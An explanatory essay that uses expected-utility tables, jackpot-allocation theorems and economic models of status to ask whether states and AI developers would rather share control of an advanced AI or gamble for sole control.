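# Do states and AI developers want to be first? Positional and winner-take-all preferences toward advanced AI

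## What it means to want to be first

A positional preference is a preference, held for its own sake, about how much one has compared with others. In the case of advanced AI, it is the wish of a government, company or person to be ahead in building or controlling the technology, regardless of what the lead would let them do. Such preferences affect whether rivals can agree to share. If advanced AI makes the world many times richer, a guaranteed share of the gain should be more than most parties know how to use, and gambling on getting all of it should look foolish by comparison. This reasoning works for parties who want the things AI can produce, but works badly for a party who wants to win. Whether any of the governments and companies now building advanced AI have positional preferences is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without definitions because several quite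 different motives can lead to the same race.

### Half, or a coin toss for the whole

Suppose two principals are about to gain control of a very capable AI system. A principal is a state, company or person whose aims an AI system is meant to serve. The two can run the system as a shared AI, one that serves several principals on terms they have agreed on, and each take a guaranteed 50% share of its resources and decisions. Or they can toss a fair coin, with the winner getting full control and the loser getting nothing. The coin toss is the simplest example of a lottery, a random draw that gives one principal full control at odds the parties accept beforehand.

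The case is deliberately artificial. The AI is worth the same under either option, the toss uses no resources, and both sides keep their word. A race, by contrast, is a contest, meaning a competition in which the winner takes control and each side spends heavily to shift odds that nobody has accepted. Real bargains also suffer from commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Without these complications, the choice between the half and the coin can depend only on what the two principals want.

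Most people would take the half, because they have diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. Half of a very capable AI might cure the diseases and pay for everyone's retirement, and the other half would add less. The toss stakes the first half to win the second at even odds, which is a poor bet for anyone who values the first half more. States seem to be cautious in the same way. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Ben Walker's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that people avoid betting all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, which is the same bet as here, and that a state will hardly ever risk its whole territory to extend it by a tenth. The territorial example is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a state that cared only about its expected acreage would refuse that gamble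 unless the chance of losing were below about one in eleven.

A principal with linear returns values each further unit of resources as much as the last, regardless of what others have. For example, it might want as many happy people as possible, and twice the resources would support twice as many. Such a principal is indifferent between getting half the resources for certain and tossing a coin for all or nothing, because the toss also yields half on average. A slight improvement to either option would make the principal prefer it.

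A principal will want the coin toss over an even split only if the second half of the resources is worth more to it than the first. This can be true without a rival, as when the principal has one huge project that half the resources would leave unfinished and useless. It can also be true because the principal wants to be ahead of its rival, which an even split rules out. If it places little value on being level and a great deal on being alone at the top, it will prefer an even chance of the top to a certain tie.

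### Goods that growth cannot supply

The vocabulary for wanting to be first comes from economics. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of economic growth helps satisfy the wants for distinction, for access that others lack, and for positions of leadership. He called the things people want in this way positional goods but never defined the term precisely. In *What is a positional good?*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's definition as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

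The limit on supply may be physical, as with Old Master paintings and unspoilt landscapes, or social. A status symbol loses its point as more people acquire it, and a holiday spot valued for being undiscovered loses that quality once enough people find it, even if the beach is as pretty as before. Hirsch also included leadership, which he thought was less enjoyable when shared, as a road is when crowded. Of his examples, leadership is the closest to a shared AI, whose principals would have to make decisions jointly. It also shows that a leader may dislike sharing command simply because they hate having to consult others, even if they don't care about rank.

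Robert Frank, the economist who has since done most to develop the term, changed its meaning. He uses it for a good whose usefulness to its owner depends on how it compares with what other people nearby have. His example in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) is a nice suit, meaning one that compares well with the suits others are wearing. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank 2005) illustrates the idea with two hypothetical choices. Most people, he reports, would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than in a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Nothing was at stake in these answers, but they make it plausible that the same person can care about rank in one thing and hardly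 at all in another. A principal might therefore care intensely about who builds the most powerful AI and much less about who has the better hospitals.

Hirsch's and Frank's ideas differ in a way that affects how to interpret evidence of competition. Hirsch counts a stretch of coast with access to the sea as positional because nobody can make more of it, even though people want it for swimming. Tyssedal infers that wasteful competition can arise even where no one cares about status, because a fixed supply of something desirable is enough to start it. Hirsch illustrated this waste with the career ladder, on which people study for ever longer to reach the same number of senior jobs. Companies that try to outspend each other on AI could be in a similar position, so their rivalry alone does not prove that any of them wants to be above the others.

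### More, more than a rival, and first

People often run together three wishes that a principal might have. One is simply to have more. Another is to have more than a rival, which puts the value in the gap between the two. The last is to be first, which puts the value in the place at the top and is indifferent to the size of the lead, at least once the lead is safe. In ordinary competition all three recommend the same thing, namely trying harder. They separate when the changes are less ordinary:

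| Change | Wants more | Wants more than a rival | Wants to be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared AI doubles in size, with an even split before and after | Better off | No change | No change |
| An even split becomes 45% against the rival's 30%, and the rest goes to waste | Worse off | Better off | Better off |
| A lead of 60% to 40% becomes 90% to 10% | Better off | Better off | No change |

The middle row is the alarming one because it describes parties who would sacrifice something to make the total smaller. Scholars of international relations use a related term, relative gains, for what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. A state concerned with relative gains may reject a treaty that would enrich it because the treaty would enrich its rival more. The bottom row depends on what "first" means. If a principal wants to dominate, and a bare majority isn't enough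 for that, it may care only about the move from 60% to 90%.

Wanting to be ahead or to be first does not by itself make a principal prefer the coin toss to a guaranteed half. At an even split, a principal who wants more than its rival is level. The toss offers it equal chances of an enormous lead and an enormous deficit. If it would dislike the deficit as much as it would like the lead, the toss has no advantage, and if it would dislike the deficit more, it takes the half. The toss is attractive if the principal values a tie closer to a loss than to a win. A winner-take-all preference is the extreme version, giving nearly all its value to being first or dominant and little to any smaller share. A principal with that preference considers a guaranteed half not much better than losing.

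### Rank for itself, and rank as a means

A party often wants to be ahead because of what would happen to it if it were behind. Frank compares competition over houses to an arms race, but notes that the stakes differ. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, whereas a country that is less well armed may lose its independence. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose definition Tyssedal sets beside Hirsch's, mainly have this sort of case in mind. They call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution. Their main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which people use to compete for other things. A litigant, for instance, wants a better lawyer than the other side's only in order to win the case.

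In AI, the clearest example of rank as a means is the fear that a rival will use its lead. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers. A state would have reason to sabotage a rival even if it had no wish to be first itself, as long as it expected to be at the mercy of whichever state was.

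A state that wants to lead in AI for safety would respond differently to a guarantee than one that wants the lead for its own sake. If each were offered a half share of a shared AI, with safeguards so strong that neither partner could ever use it against the other, the state seeking safety would have what it wanted and should stop racing. The other state would lose out, because the safeguards would rule out the lead it was after. Nobody has such safeguards to offer, and without them the two states will look much the same from outside. States that want only safety can even end up in the race that the other kind would choose. This happens through the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

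### A winner-take-all preference and a winner-take-all payoff

The phrase "winner takes all" usually describes a competition rather than the preferences of the people in it. *What is Wrong With Winner-Takes-All?* (2025), an article in political philosophy, defines it as a competition in which a few top performers collect a large part of the prizes and everyone else gets far less, including those who came a close second. Its examples, from work by Frank and Philip Cook, include the markets for novelists, classical musicians and elite athletes. Many novelists would be happy with a steady middling income, but the market offers few such incomes.

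A winner-take-all payoff in AI, in which whoever gets there first ends up with nearly everything, would likewise be a fact about the technology. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how it might come about. In some scenarios, the first to create superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in general, gains a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, known as a decisive strategic advantage. That one party could then decide the whole future. They claim only that such extreme concentration is more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in more familiar circumstances, not that it is likely.

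A laboratory founder might regard second place as failure even in a market where it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That founder has a winner-take-all preference, although the payoff is not winner-take-all. It is at least as easy to imagine the reverse, in which two cautious governments with diminishing returns would each gladly settle for half but face a technology that gives the loser nothing. These governments have a strong reason to share the AI, because sharing changes the payoff, which was their only problem. The founder would still want to be first after such an agreement. A statement such as "whoever leads in AI will rule the world" is therefore weak evidence about the speaker's preferences, because it is a forecast about payoffs that someone who dreaded the prospect could also make.

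### How the question came up in writing on AI

By 2010, people discussing how to build a "friendly" AI, one that would give human beings what they value, had noticed that some values cannot be satisfied for everyone at once. If every household gets a fine garden, people who like gardens are happy, but those who wanted the finest garden in the street are no closer to having it. Even an AI that managed the hard task of satisfying all the gardeners could not satisfy all the competitors, because it could raise one person's rank only by lowering another's. Nor could it talk people out of wanting rank if its whole purpose was to preserve their goals. One reply was that people care about different rankings, so many of them can be near the top of one they care about. Sceptics doubted that anybody chooses which rankings to care about. Others doubted that rank matters most to people, and thought that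 most would prefer an ordinary modern life, with its medicine and plumbing, to being a king in 4000 BC.

Bostrom and colleagues assume, more hopefully, that most actors have fairly fast-diminishing returns to wealth. Because nobody yet knows who will create advanced AI, or when, they argue that nearly everyone would benefit from a scheme that, like insurance, spread some of the winnings. It might also be cheap, since 5% of the output of a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than today's would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. They extend the assumption to power, suggesting that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none.

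The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so this is the coin toss again at longer odds, and the answer Bostrom and his co-authors expect is surely right for most people. But people may refuse the gamble because the life they would give up is their own, however fast or slowly the value of power declines. The example doesn't cover the choice facing a head of government or of a large company, whose personal freedom is not in question and who must choose between some power over others and a chance of much more. Bostrom and his co-authors also write of "typical individuals", and people who have fought their way to the top of a state or an AI company may not be typical in how they value power.

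Fifteen years after the friendly-AI debate, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill gave a reason to think that abundance might make the difficulty worse. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that as people grow very rich, they satisfy the wants that have fast-diminishing returns and spend the rest on other wants. Altruism may be one of these, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would take a larger share of spending than it does now. But people may also want to own galaxies as collector's items, to see ever more shrines to themselves, or to have more galaxy-sized art installations than their "cosmic rival" has. The last desire is purely positional, since a rival's installations threaten nobody.

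If they are right, the calculation about 5% of output is somewhat less reassuring. It shows that the wants money can satisfy would be cheap to satisfy, but very rich principals would have stopped thinking about those wants. Forethought also expects little gain from trade between parties whose wants are linear in resources, unless the same resources can serve both, and no trade could satisfy two principals who each want the larger collection. All this concerns what people might want after the technology has made them rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim only that such wishes are coherent, not that anyone who now has power over AI development holds them.

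## How different preferences rank a share against a lottery

Economists usually compare a sure thing with a gamble using expected utility. They give each possible outcome a number, its utility, that represents how much a party wants it. To value a gamble, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, and they assume that the party picks the option with the highest total. The party doesn't need to have these numbers in mind, because mathematicians proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so we can give 0 to having none of a shared AI and 1 to having all of it. A fair draw between two principals for the whole AI then scores 0.5, and whether a party prefers the draw or a guaranteed half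 depends on whether the half scores less or more than that.

### Six ways to value a share

Let s be the share of the AI that a party ends up with, and suppose its one rival gets the rest. The last column of the table gives the smallest guaranteed share the party would accept instead of the draw.

| What the party values | Sure half | Fair draw for everything | Choice | Smallest sure share it would accept |
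|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of s (diminishing returns) | 0.707 | 0.5 | Half | 0.25 |
| s itself (linear returns) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | 0.5 |
| Its own share minus the rival's | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | 0.5 |
| The square of s | 0.25 | 0.5 | Draw | 0.707 |
| Only having 0.8 or more | 0 | 0.5 | Draw | 0.8 |
| Only not falling below 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Half | 0.2 |

A party that cares about the gap between its share and its rival's scores outcomes from −1 to 1. An even split scores 0, and a coin toss for the whole AI averages 0 because winning and losing cancel out, so caring about the gap does not by itself make the party gamble. In these choices it behaves like a party with linear returns, because when two parties divide a fixed whole, the gap is twice one's own share minus one. The two would choose differently if the toss destroyed a tenth of the AI. The party with linear returns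 would then prefer the even split, because its average from the toss would fall to 0.45. The party that cares about the gap would still be indifferent, because the gap averages zero however small the prize.

The last column also shows how much room two parties have to agree on a split. If both value the square root of their shares, each would accept a quarter, so any split from 25/75 to 75/25 is at least as good for both as the toss. If they instead value the square of their shares, each would insist on about 71%, so no split is acceptable to both.

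Sharing can still work when only one party prefers to gamble. If one party values the square of its share and the other the square root, a split of 73% to 27% is worth 0.53 to the first and 0.52 to the second, and both beat the 0.5 each expects from the toss. The cautious party gives up part of an even share so that the other will agree not to gamble. Agreement is easiest between a party that only wants at least 80% and a party that only wants at least 20%, because an 80/20 split gives each of them everything it cares about. If the second party instead values the square root of its share, no sure split works, because the remaining 20% is worth only 0.447 to it, less than the toss.

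Writers on AI often assume that the parties are on the cautious side of this table. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that the United States and China agree in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that both could accept because they value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having it all. This holds for a party that values the square root of its share (0.447 for the guarantee against 0.2 for the gamble), and for one that only needs to stay at or above 20%. A party that values its share linearly would be indifferent. A party that values the square of its share would much rather gamble (0.04 against 0.2), and so would one that wants at least 80%. The promise about sovereignty suggests that the proposal assumes the 20% floor, which is a reasonable guess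 about how governments think.

### First, second or level

A wish to be first does not fit on a curve of this kind, because the value jumps when one party overtakes the other. It is simpler to value the places directly, with first place worth 1, second place worth 0, and a tie worth t. An even split is a tie, so it is worth t. The fair draw is worth 0.5, since each party has an even chance of finishing first. A party with this preference therefore prefers the draw only if t is below 0.5.

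How a party ranks a share against a lottery therefore depends on what it dislikes about a tie. Two high jumpers who would rather share a gold medal than risk it in a jump-off value the tie above one half. If a government only minds having anybody above it, a tie is as good as a win, so t is 1 and the government should never gamble away an even split. If it wants everybody below it, a tie is as bad as coming second, so t is 0. Taken literally, "we must not fall behind" expresses the first preference and "we must be ahead" the second, though they sound alike in a speech.

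The trouble gets worse when the parties are unequal. Suppose one has more chips and better researchers, and the split on offer is 40/60. If only rank counts, the weaker party gets nothing from its 40%, because it is certain to be second. It would prefer a draw at 40/60 odds, which gives it a 0.4 chance of being first. The stronger party prefers the split, because the draw would reduce its chance of being first from 1 to 0.6. No other arrangement is better than the split for both, since the stronger party already has all it wants. Changing the odds of the draw doesn't help either, as long as exactly one party can be first, because raising one party's chance lowers the other's by the same amount.

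Two parties that care only about rank disagree over whether to split or draw, which is a different problem from a taste for gambling. If both parties instead value the square of their shares, both choose the draw, which is worth 0.4 to the weaker party and 0.6 to the stronger, while the split is worth 0.16 and 0.36. If both value the square root, both keep the split. Parties that care only about rank would both prefer a tie to the draw if they valued it above 0.6, but the stronger party would have to give up the certain first place it gets from the split.

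### When a party wants both resources and rank

Few governments would care only about rank. A more plausible government puts some weight, w, on being the sole leader and 1 − w on the square root of its share. If a tie doesn't count as leadership, a guaranteed half share scores (1 − w) × 0.707. An even lottery for the whole scores 0.5 whatever w is, because the winner scores 1 on both parts and the loser scores 0 on both. The government therefore prefers the lottery when w exceeds about 0.29.

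If this party cared only about resources, it would strongly prefer a guaranteed half to the lottery, and would accept even a guaranteed quarter. But it will gamble if being the sole leader makes up a little under a third of what it cares about.

But if a tie earns half the credit for first place, the draw never scores higher for any w below 1. The half scores (1 − w) × 0.707 + w × 0.5, a weighted average of 0.707 and 0.5 that stays above 0.5. If the credit for a tie, t, is between these cases, the draw scores higher once w exceeds 0.207 / (0.707 − t). That threshold is about 0.45 if a tie earns a quarter of the credit, and about 0.67 if it earns 40%. To predict which option a government that cares a great deal about leading in AI would choose, we would therefore also need to know how it would feel about leading jointly.

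Such a party also has a better gamble than the draw for everything. Suppose two of them agree to split the AI 51/49 and toss a coin for the larger part. Each gets nearly the same resources either way and has an even chance of being the sole leader. Both now score about (1 − w) × 0.707 + w × 0.5, even if they give a tie no credit. That is better than both the plain half and the draw for everything, for any w between 0 and 1. So a party that wants to be first, but has ordinary diminishing returns to resources, has a reason to gamble over the lead but not over the whole AI. This works only if the party counts a two-point margin won by a coin toss as being first. Many wouldn't, and a party that means "dominant" by "first" is closer to the one in the table that wants at least 80%.

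### Why a sagging curve favours lotteries

A graph can show these rankings, with the party's share on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and its utility on the vertical axis. For every preference in the table except the comparison with a rival, the curve runs from the bottom left, where the party has nothing, to the top right, where it has everything. A straight line between those two corners gives the value of the lotteries. The point halfway along it is the fair draw, and the point a fifth of the way along is a 20% chance of everything. The curve gives the value of having the share for certain, so wherever it is above the line, the party prefers the sure share to a lottery with the same average.

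*Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill 1998) explains that a concave curve, which bulges upwards between any two of its points, describes someone who avoids risk, while a convex curve, which sags, describes someone who seeks it. The square root is concave and, at one half, lies 0.207 above the straight line joining its endpoints at 0 and 1. The square is convex and lies 0.25 below the same line at one half. The smallest sure share that a party would take over an even chance of all or nothing is found where a horizontal line through the straight line's midpoint meets the party's curve. This is to the left of the midpoint for the square root, at 0.25, and to the right for the square, at 0.707.

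A party's curve can be convex over some shares and concave over others, in which case it will gamble over the first range but not the second. The party that wants at least 80% is an extreme case. Its curve is flat at zero until 0.8 and then jumps to its maximum, so the party would gamble any smaller share for a chance at 80% but has no reason to gamble for the last 20%. If two such parties toss a coin, the loser can keep 20% of the AI without making the winner worse off. An all-or-nothing draw would take that 20% from the loser without benefiting the winner, even though both parties have winner-take-all preferences.

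A utility curve may be convex because a project is useless below a certain size, and some economists have derived convex stretches from a concern for status. Forethought also includes convex preferences among those that very rich people might spend most of their resources on. On that view, s² is an odd way to value a share s of the world today but might become more important later.

### Jackpots among risk-seekers

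Economists have mostly ignored risk-seekers, whose utility curves are convex. In 1890, Alfred Marshall thought the pleasures of gambling were likely to produce "a restless, feverish character", and most later work on how people share risks has assumed that everyone is cautious. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* and work out what risk-seekers would agree to.

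Lauzier and colleagues begin with a group whose members hold equal shares of a fixed sum. If all the members are strictly risk-seeking, each would rather roll a fair die with one side per member, and give the whole sum to the member whose number comes up, than keep its equal share. They call this a jackpot allocation because, whatever the result, exactly one member gets everything and the others get nothing.

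Their main theorem extends the example to any division of any non-negative total. The method lays the parties' shares end to end along a line of length one, picks a point on the line at random, and gives everything to the party whose stretch contains it. A party with a 30% share then wins 30% of the time, so on average it receives the same amount as before, but it now gets either everything or nothing. Risk-seekers prefer a wider spread with the same average, so any division among them that is not a jackpot can be improved on. Only jackpots are therefore Pareto-optimal, which means that no other arrangement would make one party better off without making another worse off.

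If the total is fixed, the converse also holds, and every jackpot is Pareto-optimal whatever the odds. A 90/10 draw is as efficient as a fair one, so the parties can't use efficiency to choose the odds and would still have to bargain over them.

Uncertainty about the total can change which lottery is best, which matters for AI because nobody knows how much an advanced system will be worth. In one of their examples, the total could be anything from 0 to 1, and one party's utility is three times the square of what it gets while the other's is four times the cube. If they draw lots without regard to the total, their expected utilities add up to 1. They do better if the first party takes everything when the total is below three quarters and the second takes everything when it is above. Their expected utilities then add up to about 1.11, because the second party's utility rises most steeply when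 there is a lot to win.

The results require a randomising device, such as dice or a roulette wheel, that is independent of the total the parties are dividing. They also require a floor below which nobody can fall, because without one two risk-seekers would keep raising the stakes with money they did not have. Lauzier and colleagues mention Nick Leeson, the derivatives dealer who kept gambling in 1995 until Barings Bank was ruined. Their mathematics sets the floor at zero, but zero can represent ruin, and it might have to for a state that lost control of AI to a rival.

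A group with both risk-seeking and cautious members need not gamble as a whole. Lauzier and colleagues prove that in any Pareto-optimal arrangement, the risk-seekers compete among themselves for a jackpot that only one of them can win, while the cautious members share so that their payoffs rise and fall together. If five governments ran a shared AI and two were risk-seeking, the three cautious ones could therefore receive steady shares while the other two drew lots for the rest. In some arrangements, the cautious members also bet as a group against the risk-seekers.

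These theorems apply to parties that value the square of their shares, or that have any other utility curve that rises without jumps and gets steeper throughout. They do not apply to the parties in the table that have a threshold or care about rank, because Lauzier and colleagues assume that utility rises smoothly and that each party cares only about its own amount. As the 40/60 case shows, parties that care about rank may be unable to agree on a draw.

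Lauzier and colleagues also doubt that most real people are consistent gamblers. Psychologists have found that people overweight small chances of a gain and underweight large ones, which is how someone can buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. In the formula Lauzier and colleagues use, with its parameter set to the average estimate, a one-in-eight chance gets a weight of about 0.19 and an even chance about 0.46. The jackpot is then Pareto-optimal, and can beat equal shares for everybody, when there are eight or more similar parties and the stakes are moderate enough that each further dollar is worth about as much as the last. With two parties and the same stakes, each prefers a sure half, valued at 0.5 of the total, to an even chance of winning everything, valued at about 0.46.

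Large stakes also favour sharing. Lauzier and colleagues prove that if utility flattens enough as sums grow, everyone prefers an equal share to a chance at the whole once the total is large enough. They cite an experiment by Chark and colleagues (2020), who used state lotteries in China to offer one chance in 100,000 of winning about a million dollars and found that people became cautious at that scale. Even then, the theory predicts that members of a large group would each put a small part of their share into a pot that one of them would win. The stakes in controlling advanced AI are enormous and only a few parties are competing for it, so if principals resemble the subjects of these experiments, they should want to share.

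This holds for gains, but people tend to seek risk when they face losses. Lauzier and colleagues point to an experiment by Grimm and colleagues (2021), in which subjects preferred to share risks when they stood to gain and to gamble when they stood to lose. Half of an advanced AI is a gain to a government that expected nothing, but a laboratory that is a year ahead and already thinks of the whole as its own may see the same half as a loss and be drawn to a gamble to avoid it. The front-runner would then be the hardest to persuade to share, even if it had no interest in rank.

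### Measuring the curves

All these numbers depend on assumed curves, which are not based on measurements of any government or company. One can get any answer one likes by choosing the curve.

Models of AI races have the same weakness. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and the size of the winner's advantage is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0.7 it gets 0.3. When the advantage is smaller, a less terrible loss of control over the AI is enough to make a pause by both states stable. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of catastrophe on surveys of researchers, but they choose the size of the winner's advantage themselves. That number combines hostility between the rivals, which is at least partly a preference,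 with the speed at which a win turns into military power, which is a fact about the technology. Even a good estimate of it would therefore not show whether the states wanted to dominate each other.

O'Neill's more radical objection is that the shape of the curve has no meaning for most decisions in international politics. A curve is concave if equal steps along the horizontal axis bring smaller and smaller steps up the vertical axis. That makes sense only if the horizontal axis measures something with equal steps, such as money. There is no such quantity for joining an alliance or going to war. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita once dealt with this by placing defeat, peace and victory at equal distances along the axis. O'Neill replies that an analyst who split defeat into "losing badly", "losing" and "losing indecisively" would move the points and could reclassify a cautious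 leader as reckless.

Even a proper scale may not settle whether someone seeks or avoids risk, because there may be several proper scales. O'Neill imagines an investor who leaves $10,000 to grow for ten years and whose utility is the annual interest rate raised to the power 3/2. This utility is convex in the interest rate, so the investor seeks risk on that scale. For rates above about 6%, the same utility is concave in the final sum, so the investor avoids risk on that scale.

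How a principal's utility changes with its share of an AI depends on what is being shared, even though a share looks like a safer measure because it runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps. Suppose two principals settle every decision by majority vote, so that one with 60% of the votes always wins. A principal whose utility is linear in the fraction of decisions it wins would be indifferent between getting its way half the time and a coin toss that determines whether it always or never gets its way. But if its utility is plotted against its share of votes, the curve stays at the minimum until just past one half and then jumps to the maximum, as if the principal had a winner-take-all preference. Analysts should first check whether the voting rules explain a government's apparent preference for dominance before attributing that preference to the government.

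This objection doesn't apply to the choice between a sure half and a lottery for everything, because that choice doesn't need a scale. It involves only three outcomes (all, half and nothing), so one number, which O'Neill calls the critical probability, is enough to describe how a party ranks them. It is the lowest chance of getting everything at which the party would give up its half. The critical probability is 0.707 for a party that values the square root of its share and 0.25 for one that values the square, the same figures as in the table's column for the sure half. For a party that cares only about rank, it is t.

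Psychologists have measured critical probabilities in other settings for decades. O'Neill describes a study by Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach (1964) in which students read about a young woman choosing between a sure good income as a doctor and music school, where she hoped to do what she loved. The students stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise music. MacCrimmon and Wehrung (1986) gave business executives made-up memos from the boss that called for a risky decision.

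Researchers could ask officials or executives similar questions about a shared AI, such as what chance of sole control they would need before giving up a guaranteed 10% share, then 40%, 49%, 51% and 80%. If the chance they required rose smoothly with the share, that would suggest they care about resources. A jump between 49% and 51% would suggest they care about rank, and a jump near 80% would suggest they want to dominate. A further round could keep the respondent's share at 40% and vary the rival's, with the rest going unused, to test whether the respondent cares about the gap between the two shares.

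O'Neill also describes a test of risk preference that doesn't involve shares. Someone who would like both a sports car and a speedboat chooses between two coin tosses. The first gives them both or neither, and the second decides which one they get. Each item has an even chance in either toss, so the choice doesn't depend on which item the person likes more. Choosing the first toss shows a taste for risk. A government could face the same choice over the civil and military uses of an AI.

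Answers to such questions could still be misleading. A party that expects to negotiate has a reason to understate its critical probability, because the more willing it seems to gamble, the more its partner must offer to dissuade it. When nothing is at stake, respondents may also choose answers because they sound prudent or patriotic.

The alternative is to infer attitudes to risk from what states do. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002) did this in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, using an indicator devised by Bueno de Mesquita. They found that democracies were more averse to risk than other states, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy were readier to take risks than stable regimes. But O'Neill criticises the approach behind the indicator, which treats a state as cautious if its policies leave it about as safe from attack as it could be. A state might be in that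 position because it was lucky in its neighbours, or because the safest policy was also the best one on other grounds.

*Who takes risks?* (1997), a study of daring and caution in foreign policy, found that some people were especially willing to take risks for gains while others were especially unwilling to take them when facing losses, the reverse of the usual pattern. It concluded that leaders' character matters as well as how they frame a conflict. An average for "states" or "companies" might therefore be a poor guide to the preferences of the few people who would accept or refuse a share of an advanced AI. If one of them refused a guaranteed half, that would be stronger evidence than any questionnaire, provided that the person believed the guarantee. Otherwise they might have refused only because they doubted they would be allowed to keep their half.

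## Economic models in which concern for status leads to gambling

A party with a convex utility curve prefers lotteries, and several economists have traced such curves to a concern for status. The people in their models are cautious about money and take no pleasure in risk, but they gamble because status is scarce and a win may bring more of it.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although people with diminishing returns to money should buy only insurance. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained this with a utility curve that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. Someone at the lower end of the convex stretch insures their house because a fire would move them down the steep part of the curve below, and buys a lottery ticket because a big win would move them up the steep part above.

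Friedman and Savage suggested a social reason for the convex stretch, in which the two concave stretches correspond to two social classes. Extra income has diminishing returns when it only improves a worker's position among other workers, but increasing returns when it lifts the worker into a higher class. Pryor (1976) quotes this explanation in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective* and tests it on 60 pre-industrial societies. He inferred that people should gamble more where social differences are larger. He scored gambling from 0 (none reported) to 2 (economically important) and inequality from 1 to 5. Each extra point of inequality went with about 0.24 more points of gambling, after allowing for three other factors. This supports the theory, but being in North America made more than five times as much difference as a point of inequality, and Pryor did all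 the scoring himself.

A weakness of the curve was that it depended on absolute wealth. It implied that as a country grew richer, its people would move past the convex section and lose interest in lotteries, unless that section also happened to shift to higher levels of wealth.

### Passing the crowd

*Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk* (Robson 1992) removed this weakness by making utility depend on both a person's wealth and their rank in the wealth distribution. The working version, *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk* (Robson 1990), includes a simple case in which utility is u(w) + γN, where u(w) is a concave function of wealth w, N is the fraction of the population that is poorer, and γ is the weight on rank.

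Consider­ations of rank can make a fair bet attractive. For example, winning an even bet of £1,000 might take someone past 8% of the population, while losing it would let 3% pass them. On average, the bet leaves their wealth unchanged but raises their rank by 2.5 percentage points, so they take it if γ, the weight they put on rank, is large enough. In general, the curvature of their utility is u″(w) + γf′(w), where f(w) measures how many people have wealth close to w. The first term is negative because people are cautious about money. The second is positive where f(w) increases with wealth, which in a typical distribution means below the most common level of wealth. The people who gamble are in this range, which moves up when everyone gets richer.

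The formula also implies that near-equality is unstable. If almost everybody has the same wealth, even a tiny win moves a person ahead of almost everybody, so people are strongly tempted to bet. But a winner can rise in rank only by pushing others down, and nobody compensates those who fall. Robson concludes that the resulting distribution of wealth may be Pareto-inefficient.

### Equals who choose to become unequal

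In *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (2003; journal version 2005), Becker, Murphy and Werning reach the more surprising conclusion that such gambling can be efficient. Their two main assumptions are that the supply of status positions is fixed and that status raises the value of further consumption, for example because people of high status have access to clubs and friends that others can't get at any price.

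Consider two people who have 100 units of consumption between them and two positions, one high and one low. Each person's utility is the square root of their consumption, and the high position doubles it. This table compares four arrangements, with a fair coin deciding who gets the high position in the last three:

| Consumption (high position / low position) | Utility in high position | Utility in low position | Average |
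|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80, with no coin toss | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 50 / 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| 80 / 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 100 / 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

In the first row, the two people are treated equally because the one in the low position is compensated with more consumption. But that person also gets the least out of consumption. Both would rather toss a coin for the high position and split the consumption evenly. With an even split, though, one more unit is worth twice as much to the winner as to the loser, so before the toss both would agree to let the winner have more. They stop at 80/20, where a further unit is worth the same to each. A 100/0 split would leave them worse off on average, because both have diminishing returns to consumption.

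If one of the two starts out somewhat richer, the two prizes stay the same, but the richer one is more likely to win. Someone who already has at least as much as the winner's prize has no reason to enter a lottery.

Becker and colleagues extend this to a large population with many positions. In one of their examples, utility is the square root of consumption multiplied by the square root of status. If everyone starts with one unit of consumption and an equal claim on the status positions, they choose lotteries that leave the person at the top with two units, the person in the middle with one and the person at the bottom with none.

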